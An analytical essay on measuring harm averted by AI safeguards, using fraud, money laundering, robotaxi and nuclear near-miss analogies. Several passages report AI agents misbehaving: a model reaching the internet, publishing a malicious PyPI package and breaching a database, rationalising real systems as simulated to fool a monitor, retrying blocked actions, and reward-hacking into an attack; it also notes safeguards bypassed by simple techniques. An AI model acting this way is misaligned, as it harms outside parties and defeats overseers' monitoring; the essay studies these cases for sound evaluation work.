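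Letting through a random share of blocked transactions works for payments because cardholders usually report fraud within weeks. An AI developer that did the same with blocked requests would often never find out what people did with the answers. The method suits harms that the developer can observe on its own service, such as spam that a user's AI agent sends from an account on that service.

Random release also suits only harms that are small and that someone can put right. A payment company can refund a stolen $100, but nobody can undo the release of a sexual image of a real person, and the victim never agreed to take part in an experiment. The same objection rules out letting through requests for sexual images of children, for help with suicide, or for help with attacks on hospitals. For biological weapons, random release would be indefensible and useless. If one blocked request in a million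 would lead to an attack, letting 1,000 through would almost certainly produce no attack and no information, but it would add a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe.

For these harms, a developer can test the safeguard with people it has hired, or compare borderline cases that the safeguard already treats differently. It can also introduce an additional safeguard in stages if it lacks the staff or computing power to cover everyone at once. If it could cover everyone immediately, withholding the safeguard from a random half would raise the same objection as letting requests through.

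## Allowing for people who give up and people who go elsewhere

Two effects distort a count of blocked attempts in opposite directions, and the errors would cancel out only by coincidence. Some people never try because they expect a refusal (deterrence), so the count understates the safeguard's effect. Others take their attempt to another tool (displacement) and may still do the harm, so counting them as blocked overstates the effect.

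A change in the number of people blocked doesn't show whether people are giving up or going elsewhere. If a developer blocks 100 people in one month and 60 in the next (invented numbers), the missing 40 may have given up or downloaded another company's model.

### Correcting a count of blocked users

A filter averts a harmful act only if the user would have succeeded on the original system and doesn't succeed elsewhere. Suppose a filter blocks 100 users who mean to do harm. Afterwards 50 of them stop, 30 succeed with another tool, and 20 try another tool and fail (these numbers are invented). The filter averted fewer than 70 harmful acts, because many of the 70 people who stopped or failed would have failed even without it.

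| After the block | Users | Would have succeeded without the filter | Acts averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Failed elsewhere | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Succeeded elsewhere | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 18 |

The filter averted 18 harmful acts but also caused three, because three people who would have failed on the original system moved to a tool that suited them better and succeeded. The net reduction is therefore 15, which is also the difference between the 45 people who would have succeeded without the filter and the 30 who succeeded with it.

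Developers seldom know how many blocked users succeed elsewhere, but they can use tests to estimate how many would have succeeded on the original system. That number, 45 in this example, is the most successes the filter could have prevented among the people it blocked.

Deterred users need a separate term because the evidence about them is much weaker. Suppose that between 20 and 200 people made no attempt because they expected a refusal, and that a tenth of them would have succeeded. Deterrence would then have averted another two to 20 acts. The developer should report this range alongside the 15 to show how much of the total depends on a guess about people nobody observed. The term should exclude people who expected a refusal and went straight to another tool, because they were displaced, even though the move doesn't appear in any log.

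### Money that moved outside the banks

US lawmakers first aimed their anti-money-laundering rules at banks. As Judge and Kashyap recount, it soon became clear that closer scrutiny of banks might push criminal money elsewhere. In 1994, Congress expanded the duties of money services businesses, such as money transfer firms, and made it a crime to run one without authorisation. This narrowed the gap in scrutiny but left much of it open. A bank's main regulator also checks how well the bank applies the rules, whereas the tax authority supervises money services businesses, apparently not very effectively. The Treasury made clear in 2013 that the rules covered cryptocurrencies too, but compliance seems to have stayed low for years.

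A study that looked only at banks would therefore overstate what the rules achieve. If laundering through banks fell by $6 billion and $5 billion of that moved to money transfer firms (invented numbers), the rules would have prevented $1 billion of laundering.

Levi mentions another possibility. If criminals can't safely store large fortunes, the same amount of crime might continue with more criminals who each have less money to hide. The rules would then change who commits the crimes without reducing the harm.

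### The price of laundering

The economists Peter Reuter and Edwin Truman proposed using the price of money laundering to measure whether the rules against it work. Launderers usually charge a percentage of the money they handle, and effective rules should raise that percentage by making the work riskier and more laborious. Unlike a count of closed accounts, the price allows for displacement. If criminals can easily switch to a firm that doesn't check its customers, the price will hardly rise, however many accounts the banks close.

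A higher price for laundering money acts like a tax on crime. If the fee rises from 5% to 15% (invented numbers), a drug dealer with $1 million to launder keeps $850,000 instead of $950,000. We can't tell from the price how much less the dealer then sells.

The main objection is that prices also depend on demand and competition. If the rules deterred many criminals, launderers would have fewer customers and might cut their fees, which could make the rules look ineffective. A boom in the drug trade could raise fees without any change in the rules. The known fees also come largely from court cases and undercover operations, which may not be typical.

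Chinese laundering networks illustrate the problem. US officials report that these networks have won much of the Mexican drug cartels' business, partly by charging far less than their competitors. They can do this because they also make money by selling the dollars they collect from traffickers in the United States to people in China who want to move more money abroad than Chinese law allows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that handling $1 million costs a network $60,000 and the buyers pay $70,000 extra for the dollars. The network would make $10,000 even if it charged the trafficker nothing.

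The low fees could result entirely from demand for dollars in China, so they don't show that US rules have become weaker. Whatever the reason for the low fees, the rules are failing to make laundering expensive for these traffickers.

### What offenders pay for AI without safeguards

The equivalent price for AI is what offenders pay to use a model without its safeguards. If jailbroken access costs $200 a month and ordinary access to the same model costs $20 (invented numbers), the safeguards cost offenders an extra $180 a month. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the safeguards may be easy to defeat, few offenders may want what the safeguards block, or another model may serve offenders just as well.

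Models that anyone can download limit what offenders will pay. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares what different models cost to run in a long simulated attack on a company network. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With downloadable models from two Chinese companies, it cost an estimated $46 (Z.ai's GLM-5.2) and $1.19 (DeepSeek's V4-Pro), though V4-Pro did not get as far. Offenders who don't need the strongest model may therefore save money by switching.

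Some offenders steal access instead of paying for it. In one case that Anthropic describes, criminals stole AI keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A developer that bans an offender's account can't count the attack as averted if the offender comes back on a customer's account.

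### What offenders say on criminal forums

Researchers can use criminal forums to study people whom developers' logs miss. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts, spanning over 15 years, that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre uses to study the criminal underground.

Hughes and colleagues found that offenders mostly use mainstream AI products rather than tools built for crime. Skilled offenders use them for ordinary programming work, such as checking code for errors. Those with few skills get little out of them and do better with the ready-made scripts that already circulate. AI has had the most effect where offenders had already automated much of the work, as with social media bots and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues also see encouraging evidence that safeguards are helping to stop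 new AI-related harms from growing.

This affects the correction in two ways. A refusal prevents little harm when the offender can turn to a script that works better anyway. But offenders who stay with mainstream products keep running into safeguards, so fewer may switch than the supply of alternatives suggests. An earlier count cited by Hughes and colleagues found 212 services offering jailbroken models, all built on eight underlying services, but a large number of sellers is poor evidence that many customers are satisfied.

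Anthropic's September 2026 report is more alarming. It argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and describes individuals who ran campaigns against many victims. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases while the forum study looked for what is common. The forum study also excludes states and organised crime groups, and people who post about hacking may boast or keep quiet about what works. The study appeared in March 2026, before much stronger models were released, so its findings may already be out of date.

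Displacement also varies with the type of crime. Hughes and colleagues cite research showing that people who make sexual abuse images of children retrain models themselves, partly to remove restrictions. Retraining runs on consumer hardware. A safeguard on a company's image generator would prevent much less harm among these people than among casual users who have never retrained a model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

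For many displaced users, the easiest alternative is an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify it. As AISI explains, the developer can then no longer monitor or ban users or withdraw the model, and users can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on hacking or potentially dangerous biology that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

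The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. A safeguard on a closed model may therefore delay harm until an open model catches up. Several groups have estimated how long that takes.

Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index for the same purpose. The estimates for cybersecurity come from AISI, Barry (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

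| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The estimates differ on whether open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general. Within cybersecurity, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that each test one skill, but nearly seven months behind on the 32-step simulated network attack. AISI considers the longer figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

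Analysts also have to be careful about which dates they compare. The best open model in Raschka's comparison is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. When its weights came out on 4 November 2026, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, simply because another 29 days had passed. For someone estimating how long safeguards on Fable 5.1 kept that level of ability from offenders, the answer is 64 days, because after that they could download Kimi. (The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, but offenders have no need to buy American.)

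The same adjustment shortens the October estimate for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 a score of 160, a level that closed models first passed in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. If it did so, the delay was four to five months rather than six or seven. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

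None of these figures gives the delay for the newest closed models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index in December, against 337 for Kimi. Until an open model reaches 368, nobody will know how long its lead lasted.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

An open-weight developer can still leave dangerous material out of a model's training. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and compared the model with a version trained with that material included. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

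| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Because Moonshot trained both versions, comparing them gives an unusually direct measure of a safeguard's effect on a model. The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points. The effect is only about half as large for offenders who can switch models, because DeepSeek now has the best open model on this test. For them, the cuts lowered the highest available score from 90.5% to 85.7%. Moonshot's released model still solves well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

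A test by the British institute gave a similar result. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, on three simulated networks, the released model matched a closed model from June. That puts the delay at about five months, even with the cuts.

One advantage of the cuts over a filter is that nobody can switch them off after downloading the model. Someone could train the model on the missing material, but that takes more skill and effort than rewording a request.

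### When a delay is worth something

How much harm a delay averts depends on what offenders and defenders do in the meantime. In an invented example, 50 offenders each plan one attack that would succeed with a new closed model's help, and safeguards block all of them. Five months later, an equally capable open model comes out. Ten offenders have lost interest or never learn to use it. The other 40 go ahead, but defenders have fixed the flaws that half of these attacks rely on, so 20 succeed.

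After five months, the safeguards seem to have averted 50 attacks. After a year, the figure falls to 30, because the other 20 attacks were only delayed and have since happened.

Delay prevents more harm when an offender would cause harm continuously. If a scammer would steal $1,000 a week with the closed model's help, a delay of 20 weeks prevents $20,000 of theft, even if the scammer then carries on with an open model for years. The scammer could make up for the lost weeks only by working harder afterwards.

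Some offenders never switch. The forum study suggests that many prefer mainstream products, and the strongest open models are hard to run. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people would have to rent access from a company that hosts it. That company could monitor its customers, but it may not.

Defenders can also use the time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and withheld it from the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to similar models. The paper was written for Anthropic, which ran the programme. In the paper's tests, simple techniques got past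 GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

The 10,000 vulnerabilities should not be counted as 10,000 averted attacks, because attackers would never have found or used many of them, and finding a flaw protects nobody until users install a fix. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) shows that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help attackers until users receive it. To value a delay, an analyst should count the serious flaws fixed on users' computers by the time the open model arrives, rather than the flaws defenders have found.

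A very short delay may achieve little by this standard. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to fix an urgent flaw in a browser that updates itself, but probably not to update a hospital's equipment.

Some commentators, including Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, think that open models have made such restrictions pointless. But when Uren wrote in June, the best open model performed like closed models from before Mythos Preview, so withholding Mythos Preview still kept some capabilities from attackers. The argument is stronger for any one level of ability than for safeguards in general. Attackers can now download a model as capable, or nearly as capable, as the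 one Anthropic restricted in April, but safeguards on newer closed models can delay them again. AISI found in December that the gap between open and closed models had stayed about the same while open models had become more capable. Defenders therefore keep getting a few months' warning, but the attacks they are warned of are increasingly capable.

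## Estimating accidents averted

Accidents are often easier to estimate than misuse. They usually involve no deliberate attempt to get round a safeguard, and faulty software doesn't move to another provider when a safeguard stops it. A developer can also log exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for an accident, such as the tasks its AI agents carry out, and can often rerun the same situation with the safeguard switched off.

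### Accidents per task or per mile

Suppose a company's agents accidentally delete files 40 times in 2 million tasks one year. The company then requires a person to approve deletions, and the next year it counts 60 accidents in 6 million tasks. The number of accidents has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 20 to 10 per million tasks. At the old rate there would have been 120 accidents, so the approval step averted about 60, if the tasks were equally risky in both years.

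Researchers have developed this method furthest for driverless cars, comparing an AI system with human drivers. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million miles that robotaxis from the company Waymo drove without a human driver, up to September 2025. It compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same counties, adjusted for place, day and hour. The researchers work for Waymo, but a journal has accepted the paper after peer review, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

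The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, did a separate study. Its preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with police records of human crashes.

| Study | Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | Any injury | 82% | 77% to 88% |
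| Scanlon and colleagues | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% | 80% to 93% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78% to 100% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to the police | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Nonfatal injury | 81% | 68% to 89% |

A crash has to mean the same thing for driverless cars and human drivers if their rates are to be compared. Around half of human crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), while driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage until 2025. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions of incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 64 of 372 driverless Waymo incidents, which gives 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers.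 Counting all 372 would have given about 7.4 and made Waymo look more dangerous than people.

### Disputes about the human benchmark

Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night and in dense areas, where people crash more. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that human drivers in the same places at the same hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. With that adjustment, Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Without it, the reduction would be roughly 69% to 75%, or about 180 to 230 crashes averted. The adjustment makes sense if people would otherwise have driven the same trips at the same hours.

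The choice of benchmark matters even more in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adjusts for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area. The two sources also give different rates for Waymo's own cars (0.67 and 0.31), so the percentage reductions are fairly close, at 90% and 76%. But over the 82 million miles Waymo has driven in the area, Waymo's rates imply about 500 injury crashes averted, while those of Teoh and colleagues imply about 80.

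Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collects other objections from researchers. One is that Waymo has mostly driven on slow city streets. Both studies partly address this by leaving out human crashes on freeways. Another is that remote staff assist the cars, which matters more for judging the software than for judging the service as a whole. A third is that a software update could make the cars more dangerous overnight, so past rates may not apply to the next version.

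Empty cars are harder to account for. About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of the driverless crashes in one comparison caused an injury, against 66% of human crashes. Among driverless cars with someone inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes. Empty miles are also extra driving if the passenger would otherwise have driven. If each mile with a passenger requires another mile without one, an 82% reduction per mile becomes a 64% reduction per passenger mile.

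The result can also depend on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for those in the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so newer safety features explain little of the gap. But an analysis by Impact NYC found that Waymo had a higher rate of crashes with serious injury or death than New York's for-hire drivers. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls that finding wrong. It is certainly fragile, because Waymo's published miles come from other cities, and its own figures imply only about three such crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that fatal crashes alone are still too rare for a useful comparison.

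### Learning from near misses

When serious accidents are rare, analysts can study incidents that could have become serious. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts calculate the probability that an event at a power plant would have led to reactor core damage, given what had already gone wrong.

Analysts treat the equipment that failed as failed. They give the equipment that worked its usual probability of failure, because it might have failed on another day. They then add up the probabilities of all the sequences of further failures that would end in core damage.

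Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. The second generator works, but such generators fail 5% of the time (the numbers in this section on near misses are invented). If it had failed too, there would have been a 10% chance that staff couldn't restore power before the core was damaged. Nothing was damaged, but the conditional probability of core damage, given the first two failures, is 0.5% (5% of 10%).

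The same steps work for an AI agent. Suppose an agent tidying a server tries to delete a folder of customer records, and a permission check blocks the command. The attempt has happened, so its probability is 100%. The analyst then estimates how often the check misses such a command, how often staff fail to notice in time, and how often the backup is unusable.

| Step | Without the check | With the check |
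|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to delete the folder | 100% | 100% |
| Command gets through | 100% | 5% |
| Staff don't stop the deletion in time | 50% | 50% |
| Backup is unusable | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of permanent loss | 2% | 0.1% |
| Expected harm if a loss costs $500,000 | $10,000 | $500 |

The nuclear method would give the 0.1%, which measures how close the incident came to disaster with the check in place. The harm averted is the difference between the two columns, or $9,500. (This leaves out the cost of restoring files from a backup that works.)

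The estimate depends on whether the remaining protections are independent. If the agent's login also lets it delete the backup, the chance of permanent loss without the check could be close to 50% instead of 2%. Nuclear analysts have decades of records of how often pumps and generators fail, but developers have much less experience with agents, so many of their probabilities will be guesses.

### How blocked actions inflate the estimate

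Suppose the permission check blocks 1,000 deletions in a year. A developer that counts each one as a disaster averted would claim to have prevented $500 million of damage. At $9,500 per deletion, the total would be $9.5 million. That is still too high if the blocks came from only 50 tasks, in each of which the agent kept trying to delete the same folder. Counting each task once gives $475,000, about a thousandth of the $500 million claim.

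Agents can retry after a safeguard blocks them. Anthropic tested auto mode, a safeguard that checks an agent's proposed actions before they run, on the record of an incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5. Auto mode would have denied about 1,240 of the roughly 1,880 actions (66%). When Anthropic let the model continue after a denial, it often tried something similar and was blocked again. Counting each denial as an averted accident could therefore give a total of more than 1,000 from a single incident.

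This also qualifies the claim that accidents involve no attempt to get round a safeguard. An agent with no harmful purpose may still look for another route to its goal when it is blocked, and if it finds one, the block does not avert the accident. In another of Anthropic's incidents, auto mode would have denied only 7% of the actions and might not have prevented the harm.

### Replaying an incident

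The most direct way to find out what a safeguard would have changed is to repeat the incident with the safeguard on and off. A model may respond differently each time, so the developer needs to run both versions many times.

Anthropic ran several kinds of replay after its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it to them. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

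In one test, Anthropic restarted the model from points close to its harmful actions and added a reminder not to touch systems the task didn't name. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last item in its context. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Since the rest of the record was the same, this is good evidence that the reminder changed the model's behaviour and that its effect weakened within three turns.

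Anthropic also ran existing safeguards on the records of three incidents. The cybersecurity filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the PyPI case, because it treated the model's written claim that the internet was simulated as true. It flagged about 1% of the actions when the record included that reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Such a test shows whether a safeguard would have reacted. To learn whether the reaction would have prevented harm, the developer has to let the model continue.

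Finally, Anthropic rebuilt the scenario as a simulation and ran newer models in it from the beginning. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after saying that the setting was simulated.

The test setting was in fact fake, which makes the result hard to apply to a real incident. The 31% combines how often the model concludes that the setting is fake with how often it then does harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it reaches that conclusion in 62% of the test runs and does harm in half of those. If it wrongly reached the same conclusion in only 10% of similar situations on the real internet, and still did harm in half of those, it would do harm in 5% of the situations. But if it explained away the evidence that the internet was real, the rate could stay at 31%.

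Mythos 5 seems to have explained away evidence that the systems in the original incident were real. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real. So a model's statement that it is in a simulation doesn't establish that it would behave well outside one.

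The lower rates are encouraging, but multiplying the difference between 82% and 31% by the number of real exercises would not give the number of incidents averted. The simulation software was meant to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in actual use. The newer models also differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one safeguard.

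Another experiment came closer to isolating one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that checking the company's training tasks for flaws "may have prevented more severe alignment incidents". The flaws let a model earn rewards by cheating. To test the idea, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, then simulated an attack like one that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model trained on the flawed tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's regular models never did.

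This is good evidence that such flaws can cause serious misbehaviour. But it probably overstates what the checks achieved, because without them Anthropic would have trained its models on a mixture of sound and flawed tasks. Anthropic flagged just over 10% of its training tasks in an April 2026 review. A better baseline would be a model trained on the unfiltered mixture.

### What a list of incidents leaves out

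By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Descriptions of these cases help other developers build tests, as the Hugging Face simulation shows, but the count doesn't show how often the agents misbehave or how many accidents OpenAI's safeguards averted.

To calculate a rate, an analyst needs the number of runs in which such an incident could have happened. Nineteen cases in a million runs would be about one in 53,000, while 19 in a billion would be about one in 53 million. The US database of driverless-car crashes also lacks the total needed to calculate a rate. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that the database doesn't record miles driven, and that only Waymo volunteers the figures researchers need.

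The runs used to calculate an accident rate also have to be ones in which that kind of accident could plausibly happen. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found four in total. The first search gives a rate of one incident per 47,000 records, and the second gives one per 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because the wider search included many tasks with little opportunity for this kind of accident.

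*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how hard it is to add exposure data to incident counts afterwards. The number of driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly over time, while the rate per mile fell slightly, and chance could explain both trends. The incidents came from many places, but the mileage data covered only California.

An analyst also needs the number of harmful actions that safeguards stopped. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 19 similar incidents, they caught half of the total, but if they stopped 1,900, they caught 99%.

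Finally, a list needs a rule for what to include. A better safeguard should shorten a list of only the incidents that harm outsiders, but better detection can lengthen a list that also includes blocked attempts. As with account bans, a cluster of cases in May and June could reflect a more thorough search rather than more misbehaviour.

Late discovery can also distort comparisons between months. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anyone who compared June with August before September would have missed a serious case. A developer can reduce this problem by allowing the same amount of time for each month's incidents to be discovered before counting them.

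## What can be said when the harm has never happened

Analysts can calculate accident rates from past accidents. But as far as anyone knows, nobody has used an AI system's help to cause a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, either before or after developers added safeguards against it. People draw opposite conclusions from this absence of cases.

### Two arguments from the same quiet record

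Some people argue that the safeguards must be working. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI models have safeguards against this kind of catastrophe.
2. No such catastrophe has happened.
3. Without the safeguards, one would probably have happened by now.

The first two premises are true, at least for the leading companies' models. The third, about what would have happened without safeguards, is true only if somebody wanted to cause a catastrophe, needed an AI model's help to do it, and would have done it by now. The absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence for any of these conditions.

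The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the safeguards were never needed, because a danger can be real and still rarely lead to disaster. Some people argue that a real danger would already have led to one. Geer (2015), who writes about computer security, imagines a member of the public replying to warnings of a "Digital Pearl Harbor" that if it were so likely, it would have happened by now, and that every quiet day makes it more likely that it never will. Early AI models had weaker safeguards, but they were also less able to help attackers. Even once AI makes catastrophic attacks possible, thezvi expects a long delay, because very few people want to carry them out and most of those never act.

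Experts on terrorism disagree in the same way. According to a commentary from Inside Science, authorities have caught very few terrorists trying to smuggle weapons or bombs onto airliners, and the most important effect of security is deterrence. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, doubt that security deters many terrorists, because a dedicated one could easily find a less protected target.

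An invented example shows why a quiet record can't settle such disagreements.

| | Yearly chance of catastrophe without safeguards | Yearly chance with safeguards | Chance of three quiet years with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards work | 2% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Danger was always small | 0.5% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Safeguards are useless | 2% | 2% | 94.1% |

Three years without a catastrophe are just as likely if the danger was always small as if the safeguards work. The same would be true of 1,000 such years. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls this kind of difficulty an identification problem. More data of the same kind can reduce the effect of chance, but they can't solve it because they don't show how often catastrophes would happen without safeguards.

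### Zero cases among 50,000 people

A record with no cases of a harm can still put an upper limit on how common that harm is. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an analyst who has seen no events can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons when n is more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can conclude only that its risk is probably below 3%.

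Roughly 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models while the biological weapons classifiers were off. If none of them sought help with a weapon, the rule gives a 95% upper limit of 3 ÷ 50,000, or 0.006% of people. At that limit, a developer with 100 million users (an invented number) would have 6,000 who seek such help.

The limit is valid only if Anthropic's review missed nobody. If the review would have caught only one in five such people, the limit would rise to 0.03%. Anthropic doesn't notice everything that happens on these systems. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get unauthorised access to its models, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. If five contractors behind the ambiguous conversations that the review found had been seeking a weapon, the limit would be about 0.02%.

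The contractors would also have to resemble the people of concern, which is doubtful. Counting the 133 million exchanges instead of the people would give a stricter limit of one in 44 million, but that limit would be invalid because exchanges by the same person aren't independent trials.

The upper limit is not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative may backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the data with what is already known. An analyst who assumed that all 6,000 possible dangerous people exist would greatly overstate the harm that the classifiers prevent. If the analyst had other reasons to think that about one person in a million is dangerous, finding none among 50,000 should barely change that estimate, because the expected number was only 0.05.

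### How many quiet years it takes

Suppose that without safeguards a catastrophe would happen once a decade on average. Even if the safeguards did nothing, there would be a 74% chance of three years in a row without a catastrophe. Researchers often conclude that something has changed only if the result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if nothing had changed. By the rule of three, meeting that standard takes about 30 years without a catastrophe, or about 150 years if a catastrophe would happen once in 50 years on average.

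Quiet years before then are still weak evidence that the safeguards work. In the invented example, three quiet years in a row have a 98.5% chance if the safeguards cut the yearly risk from 2% to 0.5%, and a 94.1% chance if the risk stayed at 2%. They are therefore about 1.05 times as likely if the safeguards work as if they are useless. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would raise the chance that the safeguards work from 50% to 51%. It would take almost 200 quiet years for the ratio to reach 20.

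A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than a quiet year. It would be four times as likely in any given year if the safeguards were useless (2%) as it would be if they worked (0.5%), so someone who had put the chance that they work at 50% should lower it to 20%.

When a harm would otherwise be frequent, even a short period without it can be evidence that something has changed. If attackers would shut down ten hospitals a year without a safeguard, four months with no such attack would be good evidence of a change, though the safeguard might not be the cause.

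The catastrophes that worry AI developers most are far rarer than that. As thezvi recounts, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report breaks the danger from new biological weapons into three steps. Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given group or state tries to make one, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then releases the weapon, deliberately or not. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group or state. Anthropic's overall range is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups or states.

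thezvi finds several of these numbers too low, particularly the chance of an accidental release. But even at the top of the range, which is about 0.2% a year, it would take 1,500 quiet years to reject the idea that a safeguard had changed nothing. The top is also 400 times the bottom, and a few quiet years are compatible with all of it.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

When data can't determine an answer, Manski recommends starting with the weakest assumptions the analyst can defend and reporting the whole range of answers they allow. The analyst then adds stronger assumptions one at a time and shows how each narrows the range. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, so readers can stop at the last assumption they accept.

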